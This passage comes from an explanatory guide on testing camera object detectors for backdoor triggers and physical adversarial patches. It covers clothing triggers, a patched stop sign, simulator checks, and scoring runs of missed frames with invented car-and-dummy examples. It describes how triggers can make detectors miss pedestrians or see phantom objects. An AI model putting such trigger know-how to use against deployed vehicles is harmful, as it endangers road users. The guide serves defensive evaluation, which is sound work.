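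When the trigger is a piece of clothing, the people being filmed should swap clothes and repeat the take. If one person always wears the blue shirt and another the red one, the tester cannot tell whether the detector reacts to the shirt or the person. Ma and colleagues criticise an earlier T-shirt study for filming mostly one person and for not trying the same pattern in other colours.

The tester films all six conditions at eight places, which takes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 takes. After seeing the results, the tester writes down which condition and failure limit to use, then films the plain sign, the grey square and the yellow square at 59 new places, which adds 177 takes. At three minutes per take, filming takes about 18 hours in total. If the yellow square affects none of the 59 new encounters, the upper 95 percent bound on its success rate is about 5 percent. For clothing, the second round also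 needs new people.

A patch on a public stop sign could endanger traffic, so the team should use its own signs on closed roads and in private car parks. It should also use dummies instead of people in any shot where a car drives towards a pedestrian.

### Using a simulator first

Simulation can reduce the filming needed. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the CARLA driving simulator to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors. The simulator repeats exactly the same scene with a clean object, with random noise and with an attack pattern, while the tester controls the weather, the sun's position, the distance and the viewing angle. Outdoor recordings cannot match conditions this closely. The random-noise version serves the same purpose as a control patch.

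The benchmark covers adversarial patterns rather than backdoors, but a tester can put a suspected trigger on a simulated object in the same way. A simulator could run the stop-sign test at hundreds of combinations of distance, angle and light in a day. The tester could then film the few where the detector did worst, plus some chosen at random.

A trigger that fails in simulation may still work on the road. The detector learned the trigger from photographs, and a rendered square may lack the paper texture or slight blur that the detector responds to. Before relying on the simulator, the tester should recreate several filmed takes in it and check that the detector's results match those from the film, for both plain and triggered signs. If they don't, the tester can still use the simulation to decide what to film, but should not treat it as evidence that a condition is safe.

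### Scoring failures over time

In another invented test, a dummy dressed as a pedestrian moves into the road 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. A human driver stops the car, and the dummy stays in view for 10 seconds. At 30 frames per second, this gives 300 frames. Two detectors that process the recording each miss the dummy in 10 percent of them:

| Measure (invented) | Clip A, scattered misses | Clip B, consecutive misses |
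|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Pattern | Every tenth frame | The first 30 frames |
| Longest run of missed frames | 1 frame, 0.03 seconds | 30 frames, 1 second |
| Delay before first detection | None | 1 second |
| Distance covered in the longest run at 30 km/h | 0.3 m | 8.3 m |

With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 6.9 metres to stop. If the detector in clip A had controlled the brakes, the car would have stopped about 5 metres before the dummy, ignoring other delays. In clip B, the car would have started to brake with 3.7 metres left and hit the dummy. The share of frames in which the detector fails is the same in both clips, so the tester also has to report the longest run of failures and the delay.

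The delay should start when the object first becomes large and visible enough for the reference model to find it. Otherwise, the delay would include time when a pedestrian was still hidden behind a parked van. If the detector never finds the object, there is no delay to measure, and the tester should record "never detected" instead of leaving the encounter out of the average.

Many products use a tracker, software that links boxes from successive frames into a track for each object. A tracker that bridges gaps of up to five frames would hide every miss in clip A but not the one-second gap in clip B. Scattered misses can still do harm. A tracker that reports a new object only after three detections in a row will never report one that the detector misses in every third frame. The tester should therefore score the detector's boxes and the tracker's output separately.

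In a generation attack, a phantom object that appears in only one frame may never become a track, but one that lasts half a second could make the car brake. The useful figures are therefore the number of phantom tracks and how long each one lasts.

An encounter is one object's passage through the camera's view in one take. The tester can count it as affected if the longest run of missed frames exceeds a limit based on the product, such as half a second for the invented car. Of clips A and B, only B is then affected. Encounters are easier to count than tracks, because a detector that keeps losing a pedestrian can split one person into four tracks. The share of affected tracks still helps find such breaks, as long as the report also gives the number of real objects.

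### Counting encounters instead of frames

An 8-second clip at 60 frames per second has 480 frames, but nearly all of them show the same person, shirt and lighting. If the detector's results on any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier approximation for objects in one image implies that the 480 frames provide about as much evidence as two independent frames. Filming at 120 frames per second would double the number of frames but add almost no evidence.

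In all 18 cloaking clips with a visible bear, each of the three detectors missed the wearer in more than 80 percent of frames. If the clips were a random sample of independent encounters, we could be 95 percent confident that at least 85 percent of similar encounters would have the same result. But clips from the same setting share a place and often the same people, so they are not fully independent. Counting each of the seven settings once lowers the bound to 65 percent. Treating the 11,800 frames as independent would give a margin of error well under one percentage point, which would overstate the experiment's precision.

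The independent unit can be larger than the encounter. If the tester films 20 encounters at each of three crossings, the 60 encounters still provide little evidence about other crossings. The tester should therefore resample whole places, keeping all the takes from each place together, and count places rather than encounters in the paired comparison between the yellow and grey squares.

### Image detectors and true video models

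Ma and colleagues and *CIS-BA* tested detectors on a total of 28 videos with about 28,900 frames. All the detectors were image detectors, which process each frame separately. The results are direct evidence about products that work this way, but only indirect evidence about video object detectors, which combine information from several frames, and about trackers that learn to follow an object.

A detector with memory might keep missing a pedestrian after the trigger has left the view, or it might fail only after the trigger has appeared in several frames. It could also recover from a brief trigger because earlier frames show the pedestrian clearly. The tester can show the trigger for one frame, for half a second and for the whole clip, and continue scoring for several seconds after it disappears. Shuffling or dropping frames is not a fair control for such a model, because the broken motion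 could itself cause errors.

Researchers have also attacked trackers directly. BadTrack, for example, targets visual object tracking, in which a model receives a box around one object in the first frame and has to follow that object through the rest of the video. The attack succeeds if the tracker loses the object or follows the wrong thing, so its success rate cannot be averaged with a detector's disappearance rate. A tester whose product contains a learned tracker has to test it separately, first with correct boxes and then with the suspect detector's boxes. If the tracker fails only with the detector's boxes, the fault is probably in the detector.
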